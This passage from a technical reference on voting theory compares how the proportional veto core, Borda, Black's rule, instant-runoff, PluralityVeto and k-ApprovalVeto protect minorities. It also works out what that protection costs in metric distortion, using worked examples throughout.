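Larger coalitions make almost no difference in these elections. Vetoing two out of ten options takes more than 20% of the voters, and to block an option they must all prefer the same eight others to it. A random voter ranks an option below a particular set of eight others with a probability of one in nine, or about 11%. A large random electorate is therefore very unlikely to contain such a coalition, and the core then excludes only the options that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last, which the one-vote veto rule already excludes.

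These simulations make the core look weaker than it is, because voters with random preferences form none of the cohesive minorities that the core is meant to protect. In an electorate with real camps, such as the 45 voters who all disliked *d* and *e*, larger coalitions can block options that the one-vote veto rule would let through. The core is then probably smaller than these results suggest, though the simulations do not test this.

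Small groups choosing from long lists face a different difficulty, because the core can contain several options even when it is a small share of the list. With two voters and 200 options, the core contains only 2% of the options, or about four. As the list grows, the average number of options in the core grows without limit.

Veto by consumption usually produces a single winner. In a million random elections with ten voters and ten options, it produced 1.04 winners on average, and with 100 voters the average was almost exactly one. Ties remain common with two voters, where the average approaches about 1.31 winners as the number of options grows. Ianovski and Kondratev suggest breaking ties in favour of the option with the fewest last places, then the fewest second-to-last places, and so on. In random elections with many options, this nearly always leaves one winner, even with two voters.

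### What core-based rules must give up

*Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation* (Kondratev and Ianovski, 2024) compares rules that always choose from the core. These rules never elect an option that more than *n*/*m* voters rank last, so they never elect a majority's last choice. They also never elect an option when everyone prefers the same alternative to it.

But no core-based rule can always respect a majority's first choice, and none can always agree with Borda or other scoring rules. Kondratev and Ianovski illustrate this with five voters and six options:

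- Voter 1 ranks them *c*, *b*, *d*, *e*, *a*, *f*.
- Voter 2 ranks them *c*, *b*, *f*, *a*, *d*, *e*.
- Voter 3 ranks them *c*, *f*, *d*, *e*, *a*, *b*.
- Voters 4 and 5 rank them *b*, *f*, *a*, *d*, *e*, *c*.

Three of the five voters rank *c* first, so majority rule elects it. Borda elects *b*, the first or second choice of everyone except voter 3. With six options, each voter can veto one, and these vetoes remove *b*, *c*, *e* and *f*. Voters 2, 4 and 5 all prefer *a*, *b* and *f* to *d*, so together they remove *d*. This leaves *a*, which nobody ranks higher than third and two voters rank fifth.

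As in the 60/40 example, whether *a* is a sensible choice depends on what the vote is about. Kondratev and Ianovski point out that if *c* were a voluntary treaty, voters 4 and 5 would not sign it. If the voters were instead health criteria for choosing a food, and *b* were nutritious but contained mercury, the nutrients would not make up for the mercury. The argument is convincing where one terrible result ruins an option, but where people merely have different tastes, a rule that gives all five voters something mediocre is much harder to defend.

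An option in the core can lose to every other option in one-to-one majority votes. Ianovski and Kondratev give an example in which three voters rank four options, from best to worst, as *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*; *b*, *d*, *c*, *a*; and *d*, *a*, *c*, *b*. Each voter vetoes their last choice, which removes *d*, *a* and *b* and leaves *c* as the winner. Yet everyone ranks *c* third, and each of the other options would beat it by two votes to one.

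Some of the other losses have nothing to do with majorities. If two districts vote separately and both choose the same option, one would expect them to choose it when they vote together. No core-based rule can guarantee this. Ianovski and Kondratev prove it with 12 voters, two for each of these rankings:

- *c*, *a*, *b*, *d*
- *c*, *a*, *d*, *b*
- *a*, *c*, *b*, *d*
- *a*, *c*, *d*, *b*
- *b*, *d*, *a*, *c*
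- *d*, *c*, *b*, *a*

These people can be divided into districts of five and seven so that *c* is the only option in the core of each, or so that *a* is. A rule that always agreed with its districts would have to elect both *c* and *a* as the sole winner. Ianovski and Kondratev could not think of a situation in which this inconsistency would be reasonable, and invited readers to suggest one. However, among rules that treat voters and options equally, only scoring rules avoid it, so every rule that always elects the Condorcet winner when there is one is also inconsistent in this way.

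Core-based rules are also inevitably sensitive to the list of options, because adding near-copies of an option can change the result.

### Which core-based rule is best

The most obvious way to use the core would be to treat it as a shortlist, so that the group first removes the blocked options and then holds an ordinary vote on the rest. Kondratev and Ianovski show that this is usually a bad idea, because raising an option on a ballot can make it lose. They give an example with nine voters:

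- Two voters each rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*; *b*, *c*, *a*; and *c*, *a*, *b*.
- One voter each ranks them *a*, *c*, *b*; *b*, *a*, *c*; and *c*, *b*, *a*.

Each option has three last places, too few to block it, so all three are on the shortlist. Majorities of five to four prefer *a* to *b*, *b* to *c* and *c* to *a*. Suppose the second vote breaks this cycle in favour of *a*. If the voter with the ranking *c*, *b*, *a* now moves *a* above *b*, then *b* has four last places and drops off the shortlist. The group then chooses between *a* and *c*, and *c* wins by five to four, so *a* loses because a voter moved it up. If the second vote had chosen *b* or *c* instead, a similar change would have hurt that option.

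The next table gives Kondratev and Ianovski's results for five rules. "Repeated core" means finding the core, then the core of what is left, and so on until nothing more drops out.

| Rule | Raising a winner never makes it lose | Raising a tied winner makes it win alone | An option everyone ranks last has no effect | Turning up to vote never makes your favourite lose | Turning up to vote never makes your last choice win |
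|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The core itself | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Repeated core | No | No | No | No | No |
| Core option with the fewest last places | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Veto by consumption | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Veto by consumption, with the tie-break above | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Veto by consumption with the tie-break does best among the rules that usually pick a single winner. Its one failure in the table is that a voter can get a worse result by voting than by abstaining. Suppose that two voters rank 11 options, *a* to *k*, one alphabetically and the other in reverse. The middle option, *f*, wins. If a third voter joins who ranks *f* first and the rest in alphabetical order, the winner becomes *d*, the new voter's fifth choice. This happens because the new voter agrees with the alphabetical voter about everything except *f*, so together they outweigh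 the other voter and pull the result towards the start of the alphabet.

The core itself passes this test, but only in the sense that a winning option stays among the winners when a new voter ranks it first. Suppose that three voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and two rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. The two can block *a*, so the core is *b* alone. If a sixth voter joins with the ranking *b*, *a*, *c*, the two are only a third of the voters and can no longer block *a*. The core becomes *a* and *b*, even though the new voter ranked *b* first. Kondratev and Ianovski could not find a core-based rule that guarantees a sole winner stays the sole winner when another voter ranks it first, but they also could not prove that no such rule exists.

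## Which common voting rules protect minorities best?

Ordinary voting rules also let a group keep an option out if the group is large enough. Kondratev and Nesterov work out how large it has to be, using two measures:

- *Majority power* is the share of voters a group must exceed to be sure that one of its *k* favourite options wins.
- *Veto power* is the share it must exceed to be sure that none of its *l* least-liked options wins.

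The group's members must agree on which options these are but can rank them in any order. The other voters may rank the options in whatever way hurts the group most. The smaller the share of voters the group needs, the more power it has.

When the number of options is fixed, the two measures are equivalent, because excluding *l* of *m* options means electing one of the remaining *m* − *l*. For example, if a group ranks *d* below *a*, *b* and *c*, keeping *d* out means getting one of the other three elected. A single table therefore covers both measures, showing the share of voters a group must exceed when there are four options.

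| Rule | To exclude one option (elect one of three favourites) | To exclude two (elect one of two favourites) | To exclude three (elect a single favourite) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| One-vote veto | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Borda | 50% | 62.5% | 75% |
| Black's rule | 50% | 62.5% | 50% |
| Instant-runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality with runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% |
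| Plurality | 75% | 66.7% | 50% |

Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner if there is one and the Borda winner otherwise. Under plurality with runoff, voters choose in a second vote between the two options with the most first places.

Only the proportional veto core and the one-vote veto rule let a group smaller than half exclude an option. Giving small groups this power limits what larger groups can exclude. Suppose a rule for choosing among four options let any 26 of 100 voters exclude one and any 74 exclude three. If the 74 excluded everything but their favorite and the other 26 excluded that favorite, nothing could win. So the share of voters needed to exclude one of four options and the share needed to exclude three must add up to at least 100%. Under the core and instant-runoff they add up to exactly 100%, so neither rule could improve one guarantee without weakening the other. Under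 Borda they add up to 125%.

### Where the figures come from

Under plurality, a group can lose by splitting its vote. If more than *k*/(*k* + 1) of the voters share the same *k* favourites, one of those favourites always wins, because at least one gets more than 1/(*k* + 1) of the first places and all the other options together get less. A smaller group can lose. If 74 of 100 voters share three favourites, their first places may split 25, 25 and 24, and the other 26 voters can then elect an option that all 74 rank last. With ten options, even 89 of 100 voters might not be enough to stop their shared last choice from winning.

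Kondratev and Nesterov point out that a party can safely run two candidates under plurality only if more than two thirds of the voters prefer both of them to everyone else. Under instant-runoff or plurality with runoff, more than half is enough.

For the core, the bound follows from the blocking condition, which requires a coalition's share of the voters plus the share of options it prefers to exceed 100%. A group with *k* shared favourites among *m* options prefers *k*/*m* of the list to everything else, so it blocks all the other options if it has more than (*m* − *k*)/*m* of the voters. If the group is smaller than that, the remaining voters make up more than *k*/*m* of the electorate and can block all *k* favourites by ranking them last.

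Under instant-runoff, a majority that shares several favourites can split its votes among them and still elect one, because each eliminated favourite's ballots transfer to the others until one holds more than half.

Borda has a 50% threshold for excluding one option because an option's Borda score equals the total votes it would get in one-to-one contests against every other option. An option that a majority ranks last gets less than half the votes in each contest, so its score is below average and it cannot win. The same is true of any *Condorcet loser*, an option that loses all its one-to-one contests. *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules* (2026) notes that Borda never elects one, and that other scoring rules are less likely to do so the closer their points are to Borda's.

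### A profile on which the rules disagree

Kondratev and Nesterov give an example with 100 voters and four options:

- 29 voters rank them *a*, *b*, *c*, *d*.
- 28 voters rank them *b*, *a*, *c*, *d*.
- 22 voters rank them *c*, *d*, *a*, *b*.
- 21 voters rank them *c*, *d*, *b*, *a*.

Plurality elects *c*, which has 43 first places. Borda also elects *c*, with 186 points to 165 for *a*, 163 for *b* and 86 for *d*. Even the one-vote veto rule elects *c*, because nobody ranks it last. Yet 57 of the 100 voters prefer both *a* and *b* to *c*. They are too few to be sure of electing one of their two favourites, which requires more than 62.5% of voters under Borda and more than 66.7% under plurality.

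Under the core, a group that prefers half the options to another option can block it if the group has more than 50% of the voters. The 57 voters prefer half the options to *c* and to *d*, and 57% plus 50% is 107%, so they block both. No group can block *a* or *b*. The other 43 voters all prefer *c* and *d* to either one, but their total is only 93%. The 21 who rank *a* last reach 96% (21% of the voters plus the 75% of options they prefer to *a*), and the 22 who rank *b* last reach 97%. The core is therefore *a* and *b*.

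In this case proportional veto power helps the majority, and the minority loses its favourite. Moulin's principle gives veto power to coalitions of every size, so a majority benefits whenever its vote would split under another rule.

The 43 voters do keep some influence over which of *a* and *b* wins. Veto by consumption, the rule in which all voters use up their veto points at the same time, elects *a*, but it would elect *b* if one of the 22 voters swapped *a* and *b*. Instant-runoff elects *a* either way, because *c* stays in until the final count and the ballots of the 43 never transfer to another candidate. Black's rule elects *a* before the swap. After it, *a* and *b* would tie at 50 votes each, so there would be no Condorcet winner and Black's rule would elect *c*, which has the highest Borda score.

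There is a reasonable case for electing *c*, which scores more than *a* or *b* under every scoring rule in which each step up the ballot is worth at least as many points as the step below it. Kondratev and Nesterov prove that a rule that always respects this kind of advantage cannot guarantee a group one of its *k* favourites unless the group has at least 2*k*/(3*k* + 1) of the voters. For two favourites that is four sevenths, or 57.1%, slightly more than the share held by the 57 voters in the example.

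### Why the two kinds of power usually rise together

Kondratev and Nesterov find that rules with more majority power generally have more veto power too. Instant-runoff has the most of both, plurality has the least, and plurality with runoff is in between. This makes sense if these rules differ mainly in how much vote-splitting hurts a group. A group that splits its vote is less likely to elect a favourite or block candidates it dislikes, so a rule that solves this problem helps with both.

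Unlike most common voting rules, the proportional veto core, Borda and Black's rule have little majority power but a lot of veto power. The difference is clearest when there are many options. With 100 options, to ensure that one of its three favourites wins, a group needs more than 75% of the voters under plurality, 97% under the core and 98% under Borda or Black's rule. To exclude its three least-liked options, it needs about 99% under plurality and 98% under plurality with runoff, but only 51% under Borda or Black's rule and 3% under the core.

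Under the core and Borda, an option that many voters rank near the bottom does badly, even if those voters disagree about what should win instead. A majority's favourite can lose because everyone else ranks it low. Black's rule also counts low rankings against an option when there is no Condorcet winner.

### Why the core does not always come first

The core protects small groups from a few bad options, but it is much less generous to a group that wants to exclude most of the list. Kondratev and Nesterov's formulas give these shares for ten options:

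| Rule | To exclude one | To exclude three | To exclude five | To exclude nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional veto core | 10% | 30% | 50% | 90% |
| Borda | 50% | 60% | 70% | 90% |
| Black's rule | 50% | 60% | 70% | 50% |
| Instant-runoff | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Plurality with runoff | 50% | 77.8% | 71.4% | 50% |
| Plurality | 90% | 87.5% | 83.3% | 50% |

To rank the rules by veto power alone, Kondratev and Nesterov use, for each number of disliked options, the list length at which the group needs the largest share of voters. Under the core, excluding two options is hardest on a list of three, where the group must exclude all but its favourite and needs more than two thirds of the voters. Instant-runoff ranks first because the group never needs more than a bare majority.

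If a group may exclude at most half the options, the core ranks first, because the group never needs more than 50% of the voters and often needs far fewer. This restricted comparison is the better test of minority protection, because a group that excludes nine out of ten options goes beyond protecting itself and chooses the winner.

The number of disliked options also matters for the one-vote veto rule. Baharad and Nitzan earlier found that this rule respects minorities the most, but they considered only one disliked option. Kondratev and Nesterov agree in that case. With two or more disliked options, no group smaller than the whole electorate is safe unless its members coordinate.

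### Borda and Black's rule as compromises

Kondratev and Nesterov conclude that societies that care about minority rights should choose Black's rule. They saw the core as impractical because it often left several winners, was very easy to manipulate, and posed a computing problem that has since been solved. They also cite studies in which Black's rule produces fewer voting paradoxes than Borda in three-candidate elections.

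The recommendation is hard to accept if a minority means fewer than half the voters. Dong and colleagues require, at minimum, that some group smaller than half can exclude an alternative, and Black's rule doesn't meet this requirement. In the 60/40 example at the start, Black's rule elects the Condorcet winner, *a*, which 40 people rank last.

Black's rule would also rarely use its Borda part. In *Can ranked-choice voting elect the least popular candidate?*, McCune and Wilson (2026) found a Condorcet winner in more than 99% of the real and simulated three-candidate contests they examined. The rule would therefore nearly always give the same result as one-to-one majority votes. That still offers a little protection, because a Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score (*Condorcet-Consistent Choice Among Three Candidates*, 2024).

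Borda itself is more of a compromise, and it elects *b* in the 60/40 example. But it gives the minority influence, not a guarantee. Ianovski and Kondratev point out that Borda elects the candidate with the best average position, regardless of how many voters rank that candidate last. It can therefore elect a candidate whom just under half the voters rank last, if enough of the others rank that candidate highly.

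### What the measures leave out

Both measures describe worst cases, which may be rare. McCune and Wilson studied how often instant-runoff elects the candidate with the most last places. They reduced each of 1,854 real elections to its final three candidates and filled in the incomplete ballots. Instant-runoff elected the candidate with the most last places in 2.7% of the American elections, 5.9% of the Australian ones and 9.0% of the Scottish ones. Most of the Scottish elections filled several seats, and the Scottish rate fell to 3.4% when they kept only one candidate per party.

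In simulated three-candidate elections under instant-runoff, the candidate with the most last places won 1.3% of the time when voters were spread around a single centre in two dimensions, and 8.5% of the time when they were sharply divided on both. Unless all three candidates tie, this candidate has more than a third of the last places and is therefore outside the core. So instant-runoff elected a candidate whom a coalition could have blocked in at least these percentages of elections. Average results are least informative about divided societies, where minorities most need protection.

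Dong and colleagues also stress that veto power is a worst-case measure and cannot show whether a particular decision harmed a minority. They test each option by calculating how much veto power a coalition would need to block it. In 37 of 60 cases about who should receive a kidney, and 50 of 319 about AI-written answers to ethical questions, at least one option approved by at least half the voters was bad enough for a minority to block with less than its proportional share of veto power. Nine political surveys had no such option.

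Kondratev and Nesterov also assume that people vote sincerely, which matters a lot for Black's rule. *How Many Votes is a Lie Worth?* (2026) measures manipulation by how many extra copies of an honest ballot would help a voter as much as casting a dishonest ballot. For Borda, this number grows with the number of options. For Black's rule, it can be one less than the number of voters, so with 101 voters a single lie may be worth 100 extra honest votes. This is again a worst case, and statistical studies that Kondratev and Nesterov cite find Black's rule much less manipulable than Borda.

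The assumption that groups are fully cohesive may be the most restrictive. If eight of the 28 voters who rank *b* first in the 29/28/22/21 profile move *c* above *a*, all 57 voters still prefer *b* to *c*, but only 49 prefer both *a* and *b* to *c*. Instant-runoff then eliminates *b*, and *c* beats *a* by 51 to 49. The core no longer excludes *c* either, since 49% of the voters and 50% of the options add up to only 99%.

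Micha and Kizilkaya (2026), in *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings*, describe the same weakness in proportional elections, where one member who ranks an outside option above a shared favourite can make a coalition lose its whole guarantee. They propose a guarantee that shrinks gradually, by at most one place for each outside option that disrupts the agreement. They designed it for choosing committees and complete rankings, where a coalition can lose one place and keep the others, which is impossible when there is only one winner.

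## How much does minority protection cost the majority?

Majority power and veto power show how many voters a group needs to get its way, but not how much everyone else loses when it does. That loss is hard to measure from rankings alone. Anshelevich, Bhardwaj and Postl (2015) proposed metric distortion as a way to measure it in *Approximating Optimal Social Choice under Metric Preferences*. Kizilkaya and Kempe later used metric distortion to quantify the loss from minority protection.

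### Metric distortion

Voters and options can be represented as points in a space. The distance from a voter to an option measures how bad it would be for that voter if the option won, so voters rank the options from nearest to farthest. The voting rule uses only the rankings, not the distances. Its *metric distortion* is the worst possible ratio of the voters' total distance from the option it elects to their total distance from the best option. The worst case is taken over every set of rankings and every arrangement of points that fits it.

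Suppose option *x* is at 0 on a line, option *y* is at 2, and 100 voters split evenly between them. If the rule elects *y*, the 50 voters who prefer *x* might be exactly at 0, while the 50 who prefer *y* might be just past the midpoint, at about 1. The voters' distances to *y* then total about 150, three times the total of about 50 for *x*. If the rule elects *x*, the mirror image of this arrangement is just as bad. So no rule that always names one winner can guarantee a distortion below 3.

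A coin toss would do better here, with an average cost of 100, twice that of the best option. In general, *Stable Voting Rules on the Edge of Optimal Metric Distortion* (Cai, Frank and colleagues, 2026) describes a lottery with a distortion of at most 2.1248, and no lottery can guarantee less than 2.11264. But a lottery may still pick the option that a minority cannot stand, so the rest of this section covers rules that don't use lotteries.

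The distance assumption is less restrictive than it seems. Anshelevich and colleagues show that every possible profile fits some arrangement of points, and that any option could be the best one unless every voter prefers the same other option to it. Cai and colleagues add that nobody has to believe the space is real. A rule with low distortion must do tolerably well in every space that fits the ballots, which is good evidence that it doesn't behave unreasonably.

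The table gives the worst-case distortion of several rules. The Copeland rule elects the option that wins the most head-to-head majority contests, and PluralityVeto is explained below.

| Rule | Worst-case distortion | With 10 options and 100 voters |
|---|---|---|
| PluralityVeto | 3 | 3 |
| Copeland | 5 | 5 |
| Plurality | 2*m* − 1 | 19 |
| Borda | 2*m* − 1 | 19 |
| Proportional veto core | 2*m* − 1 | 19 |
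| One-vote veto | 2*n* − 1 | 199 |

Instant-runoff does better than plurality when there are many options. Its distortion also grows with their number, but at most logarithmically.

### What is at stake in the 60/40 example

A lemma from Anshelevich and colleagues limits how much worse one option can be than another. Suppose *w* wins, *x* would have been better, and the two are a distance *D* apart.

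- A voter who prefers *w* to *x* is at least as close to *w* as to *x*, so that voter is at least *D*/2 from *x*. If *p* voters prefer *w*, the total cost of *x* is at least *pD*/2.
- Each of the other *n* − *p* voters is at most *D* farther from *w* than from *x*. The total cost of *w* is therefore at most the cost of *x* plus (*n* − *p*)*D*.

Together these give a maximum ratio of 2*n*/*p* − 1. The more voters prefer the winner to the alternative, the smaller the possible mistake.

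In the example that opens this reference, 60 people rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. If *b* wins, its total distance from the voters can be at most 200/40 − 1 = 4 times that of *a*. The ratio reaches 4 if the 60 are at *a* and the 40 are halfway between *a* and *b*, with *c* just beyond *b*. If *a* wins, its total distance can be at most 200/60 − 1 ≈ 2.33 times that of *b*, which happens if the 40 are at *b* and the 60 are halfway.

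Protecting the 40 therefore means accepting a larger possible mistake, though the rankings can't show which option has the lower cost. The gap between the two possible mistakes widens as the protected group shrinks. With ten options, a group of 11 can veto an option that the other 89 rank first. If a rule then elects something only those 11 prefer to it, the winner could cost up to 17.2 times as much as the option the 89 want, while that option could cost at most 1.25 times as much as the winner.

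### PluralityVeto

For two options, majority rule already has the ideal distortion of 3. For longer lists, nobody found a rule that reached 3 until Gkatzelis, Halpern and Shah did so in *Resolving the Optimal Metric Distortion Conjecture* (2020). Their rule searches for an option that passes a matching test and is hard to explain to voters. In 2022 Kizilkaya and Kempe found a much simpler one, *PluralityVeto*:

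1. Each option starts with one point for every voter who ranks it first.
2. The voters take turns. Each removes one point from the option they like least among those that still have points.
3. The last option to lose all its points wins.

As Peters noticed, this is voting by veto on a list that contains each option as many times as voters rank it first.

To prove that the distortion is at most 3, suppose that *w* wins and *x* is the best option. On her turn, Ann removes a point from some option *y* that came from Ben, a voter who ranks *y* first. Since *w* still had points, Ann likes *w* at least as much as *y*, so her distance to *w* is no more than her distance to *y*. Her distance to *y* is at most the sum of the distances from Ann to *x*, from *x* to Ben and from Ben to *y*. Ben is at least as close to *y* as to *x*, because *y* is his nearest option. Ann's distance to *w* is therefore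 at most her distance to *x* plus twice Ben's distance to *x*. Each voter takes Ann's role once and Ben's role once, so the total distance to *w* over all voters is at most three times the total distance to *x*.

In 2023, Kizilkaya and Kempe repaired two practical flaws in PluralityVeto. The first was that an option nobody ranked first could never win, even if everybody ranked it second. In the repaired version, every option starts in the running and drops out only when it is vetoed after its points are gone. The second flaw was that the order of turns could decide the result. In the repaired version, all voters remove points continuously at the same speed, as in veto by consumption, so the rule treats voters alike, and its distortion is still 3. It always elects one of a majority's shared favourites, but it doesn't always elect the Condorcet winner, and it can occasionally elect an option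 when everyone prefers another.

### k-ApprovalVeto

PluralityVeto weights each option by how many voters rank it first, while the proportional veto core weights all options equally. Kizilkaya and Kempe suggested a series of rules between the two, which they analysed in 2025 as *k-ApprovalVeto*. The group picks a number *k* between 1 and *m*.

1. Every voter approves their *k* favourite options. Each option's score is its number of approvals, so the scores add up to *kn*.
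2. Every voter also has *k* vetoes, which the group processes one at a time in any order.
3. A veto goes to the voter's worst remaining option. If that option has no points left, it is out, and the veto moves on to the next worst. When the veto reaches an option with points, it removes one and stops.
4. The options that are still in when the vetoes run out win.

With *k* = 1 this is the repaired PluralityVeto, and with *k* = *m* any option in the proportional veto core can win. The next table shows what happens in the 60/40 example.

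| *k* | Score of *a* | Score of *b* | Score of *c* | Vetoes of the 60 | Vetoes of the 40 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 60 | 40 | *a* |
| 2 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 120 | 80 | *b* |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 180 | 120 | *b* |

With *k* = 1, the first veto from the 60 voters eliminates *c*, which has no points, and then counts against *b*. The 60 have more than enough vetoes to use up *b*'s 40 points. The 40 use all their vetoes against *a*, which has 60 points. By the end *a* has no points left, but it wins because no vetoes remain to eliminate it.

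With *k* = 2, the 40 people have 80 vetoes against the same 60 points, so they eliminate *a* and only *b* is left. The same happens with *k* = 3, where they have 120 vetoes against 100 points. In this example, the larger camp gets *a* with any majority at *k* = 1, but needs at least two thirds of the voters at *k* = 2 or 3.

The order of the vetoes doesn't matter here, but it can in other cases. An option can win under some order exactly when no coalition blocks it. A coalition blocks an option if the coalition's share of the voters, plus the share of all approvals held by options that every member prefers to it, is more than 100%. This test is a variation on the one for the proportional veto core. For the 40 people and option *a*, the sum is 40% + 40% = 80% at *k* = 1, 40% + 70% = 110% at *k* = 2 and 40% + 66.7% = 106.7% at *k* = 3, so they block *a* at *k* = 2 and *k* = 3 but not at *k*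 = 1.

A higher *k* can also make the majority worse off without protecting anyone. In an example from Kizilkaya and Kempe, 7 of 12 voters rank the options *a*, *b*, *c* and the other 5 rank them *b*, *a*, *c*. At *k* = 2 only *a* can win. At *k* = 3 *b* can win too, if the 7 use enough of their vetoes on *c* first. Yet the 5 have little to complain about if *a* wins, since it is their second choice.

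### How much protection each k gives

To measure protection, Kizilkaya and Kempe look at coalitions whose members all put the same options at the bottom of their ballots, in any order. A rule has *mutual minority protection* of at least *ℓ* if, whenever more than a share *s*/*ℓ* of the voters put the same *s* options at the bottom, none of those options wins. With *ℓ* = 5, for example, a group of more than 20% can exclude its shared last choice, and one of more than 40% can exclude its shared bottom two. With *ℓ* = 2, only a majority can be sure to exclude its last choice. The highest possible value of *ℓ* is *m*, the number of options, which the proportional veto core achieves.

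The protection of *k*-ApprovalVeto is at least *k*. Suppose that a coalition of *t* voters ranks the same *s* options at the bottom and that *t*/*n* is more than *s*/*k*. Each voter approves an option at most once, so the *s* options have at most *sn* points in total. The coalition has *kt* vetoes, which is more than *sn*, and all of them go to these options as long as any remain. So none of the *s* options can survive.

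Kizilkaya and Kempe remark that this figure is too low for *k* = 1, where the protection is 2. A small change to the count shows that the figure is one too low for every *k* below *m*. Members of the coalition approve fewer than *m* options, so they never approve their own last choice, which is one of the *s*. The *s* options therefore have at most *sn* − *t* points. The *kt* vetoes outnumber these points whenever *t*/*n* exceeds *s*/(*k* + 1). So the protection is at least *k* + 1 for every *k* below *m*, and *m* at *k* = *m*.

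### The price

The main result of Kizilkaya and Kempe is that k-ApprovalVeto has a worst-case distortion of exactly 2 × min(*k* + 1, *m*) − 1. With ten options, the protection and its price are:

| *k* | Voters a group must exceed to exclude its last choice | Worst-case distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3 |
| 2 | 33.3% | 5 |
| 3 | 25% | 7 |
| 4 | 20% | 9 |
| 9 | 10% | 19 |
| 10 | 10% | 19 |

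The proof for *k* = *m*, the full proportional veto core, needs only the lemma above. Let *w* be an option in the core and *x* the best option. If fewer than *n*/*m* voters preferred *w* to *x*, more than a 1 − 1/*m* share of the voters would prefer *x* to *w*. Since *x* makes up 1/*m* of the list, the share of voters and the share of options would add up to more than 100%, and those voters would block *w*. So at least *n*/*m* voters prefer *w* to *x*, and setting *p* = *n*/*m* in the lemma gives a ratio of at most 2*m* − 1. The proof for smaller *k* is longer and uses a bound from a 2024 paper by Berger and colleagues.

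The core can be this bad. Take three voters and three options, with each voter ranking a different option last. Nobody has enough veto power to block anything, so all three options are in the core. But two of the voters may be located at the third option, at distance 2 from the other two options, while the third voter is at distance about 1 from all three. The total distance from the voters is then about 1 for the third option and about 5 for either of the others.

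The core's worst-case distortion of 2*m* − 1 is the same as plurality's. Countries that elect their representatives by plurality already accept this worst case, and they get no minority protection in return. Compared with PluralityVeto or Copeland, the core's distortion looks high, at least when there are many candidates.

Kizilkaya and Kempe thought the most significant question about this trade-off was whether another rule could give the same protection with lower distortion, the worst-case ratio of the voters' total distance from the winner to their total distance from the best option. They left the question open. Their figure of *k* leaves a gap between protection and distortion, but with the extra unit, the answer is no for their own measure of protection and rules without a lottery. Suppose such a rule has a protection of *ℓ*, where *ℓ* is at least 2, and slightly more than a share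 1/*ℓ* of the voters rank *a* last while everyone else ranks it first. The rule must reject *a*. Now place the majority exactly at *a*, all the other options together at a distance of 2, and the minority halfway between. With *ℓ* = 5 and 21 voters out of 100 in the minority, the voters' total distance is 21 from *a* and 79 × 2 + 21 = 179 from any other option, which is 8.5 times as much.

As the minority's share approaches 1/*ℓ*, the ratio approaches 2*ℓ* − 1, which is 9 when *ℓ* = 5. Setting *k* to *ℓ* − 1 gives k-ApprovalVeto a protection of *ℓ* and a worst-case distortion of exactly 2*ℓ* − 1. So no rule can offer the same protection with a lower worst-case distortion, although another rule might do better in typical elections.

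This answer applies only to coalitions that agree perfectly on what belongs at the bottom. Micha and Kizilkaya proposed a guarantee for groups that almost agree, but it does not cover single winners, so the best achievable trade-off for these groups is still unknown.

### Why the worst-off do not seem to gain

Total cost is a natural way to measure what the majority gives up. Kizilkaya and Kempe also tried two measures that focus on the people who do worst. A higher *k* does not do better on either, although one would expect minority protection to look better on such measures if it works.

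The first is *percentile cost*, which is the distance from an option to the voter at a chosen point when voters are ordered from closest to farthest. With 100 voters, the median cost is the distance of the 51st closest voter, and the cost at 90% is that of the 91st. Higher percentiles therefore reflect the distances of voters who are farther away. For k-ApprovalVeto, the distortion of percentile cost is at most 5 at every percentile from *k*/(*k* + 1) upwards and has no limit below that. The guarantee starts at the median for *k* = 1, at two thirds for *k* = 2 and at 90% for *k* = 9. Raising *k* therefore covers fewer percentiles without improving the bound of 5, which no rule without a lottery can beat on lists of every length.

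The 60/40 example illustrates the lost percentiles. If the 60 people are exactly at *a* and the 40 exactly at *b*, the median cost of *a* is zero, since the 51st closest voter is one of the 60, while the median cost of *b* is the full distance between the two. At *k* = 2 the rule elects *b*, which is infinitely worse by this measure. But the median cost of *a* is zero only because the median ignores the 40 people whom the rule protects.

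The other measure is *egalitarian cost*, the distance from an option to the voter farthest from it. Here the distortion is at most 3 for every *k*, which is again the best possible. The bound holds as long as, for every other option *x*, at least one voter prefers the winner *w* to *x*. If *x* is a distance *D* from *w*, that voter is at least *D*/2 from *x*, so the egalitarian cost of *x* is at least *D*/2. Nobody is more than *D* farther from *w* than from *x*, so the egalitarian cost of *w* is at most three times that of *x*. Any option that isn't Pareto-dominated therefore meets this bound, including one that 99 of 100 voters rank last.

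More refined measures have the same problem. In *Relating Metric Distortion and Fairness of Social Choice Rules*, Goel, Hulett and Krishnaswamy (2018) study the *fairness ratio*, which compares two options by the cost to the worst-off voter, to the two worst-off, to the three worst-off and so on, and takes the largest ratio. If two voters have costs of 1 and 3 under one option and 2 each under another, the totals are equal but the second option is fairer. They prove that an option's fairness ratio exceeds its distortion by at most 2. PluralityVeto, whose distortion is at most 3, therefore has a fairness ratio of at most 5, although it is designed only to keep the total cost low.

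### What distances leave out

These results are more likely to arise because distances rule out some of the conflicts in which the worst-off most need protection than because the worst-off need no special protection. Distances obey the triangle inequality, meaning that a direct route is never longer than a detour. If *a* and *b* are far apart, everyone close to *a* must therefore be far from *b*, so people who are delighted with *a* can't be nearly as happy with *b*.

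The first set of scores at the start of this reference describes such people. Counting each point below 10 as a cost, the 60 have costs of 0 for *a* and 1 for *b*, and the 40 have costs of 10 for *a* and 0 for *b*. These costs can't be distances between positions in a space. A route from one of the 40 to *b*, then to one of the 60 and then to *a* has a length of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1, so the direct distance from that member of the 40 to *a* can't be 10. The total cost is 400 for *a* and 60 for *b*, a ratio of 6.7, which exceeds the lemma's maximum of 2.33. Protecting the 40 by choosing *b* would reduce the total cost by 340.

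Milder conflicts can be represented as distances, but this lowers the ratio between the two options' total costs. In the town vote where 60 people would gain 1 unit each and 40 would lose 3, the numbers work as distances only if each of the 60 has a cost of at least 1 even when they win. With a cost of 1, the proposal costs 180 in total and the status quo 120, a ratio of 1.5. Without it, the totals would be 120 and 60, a ratio of 2.

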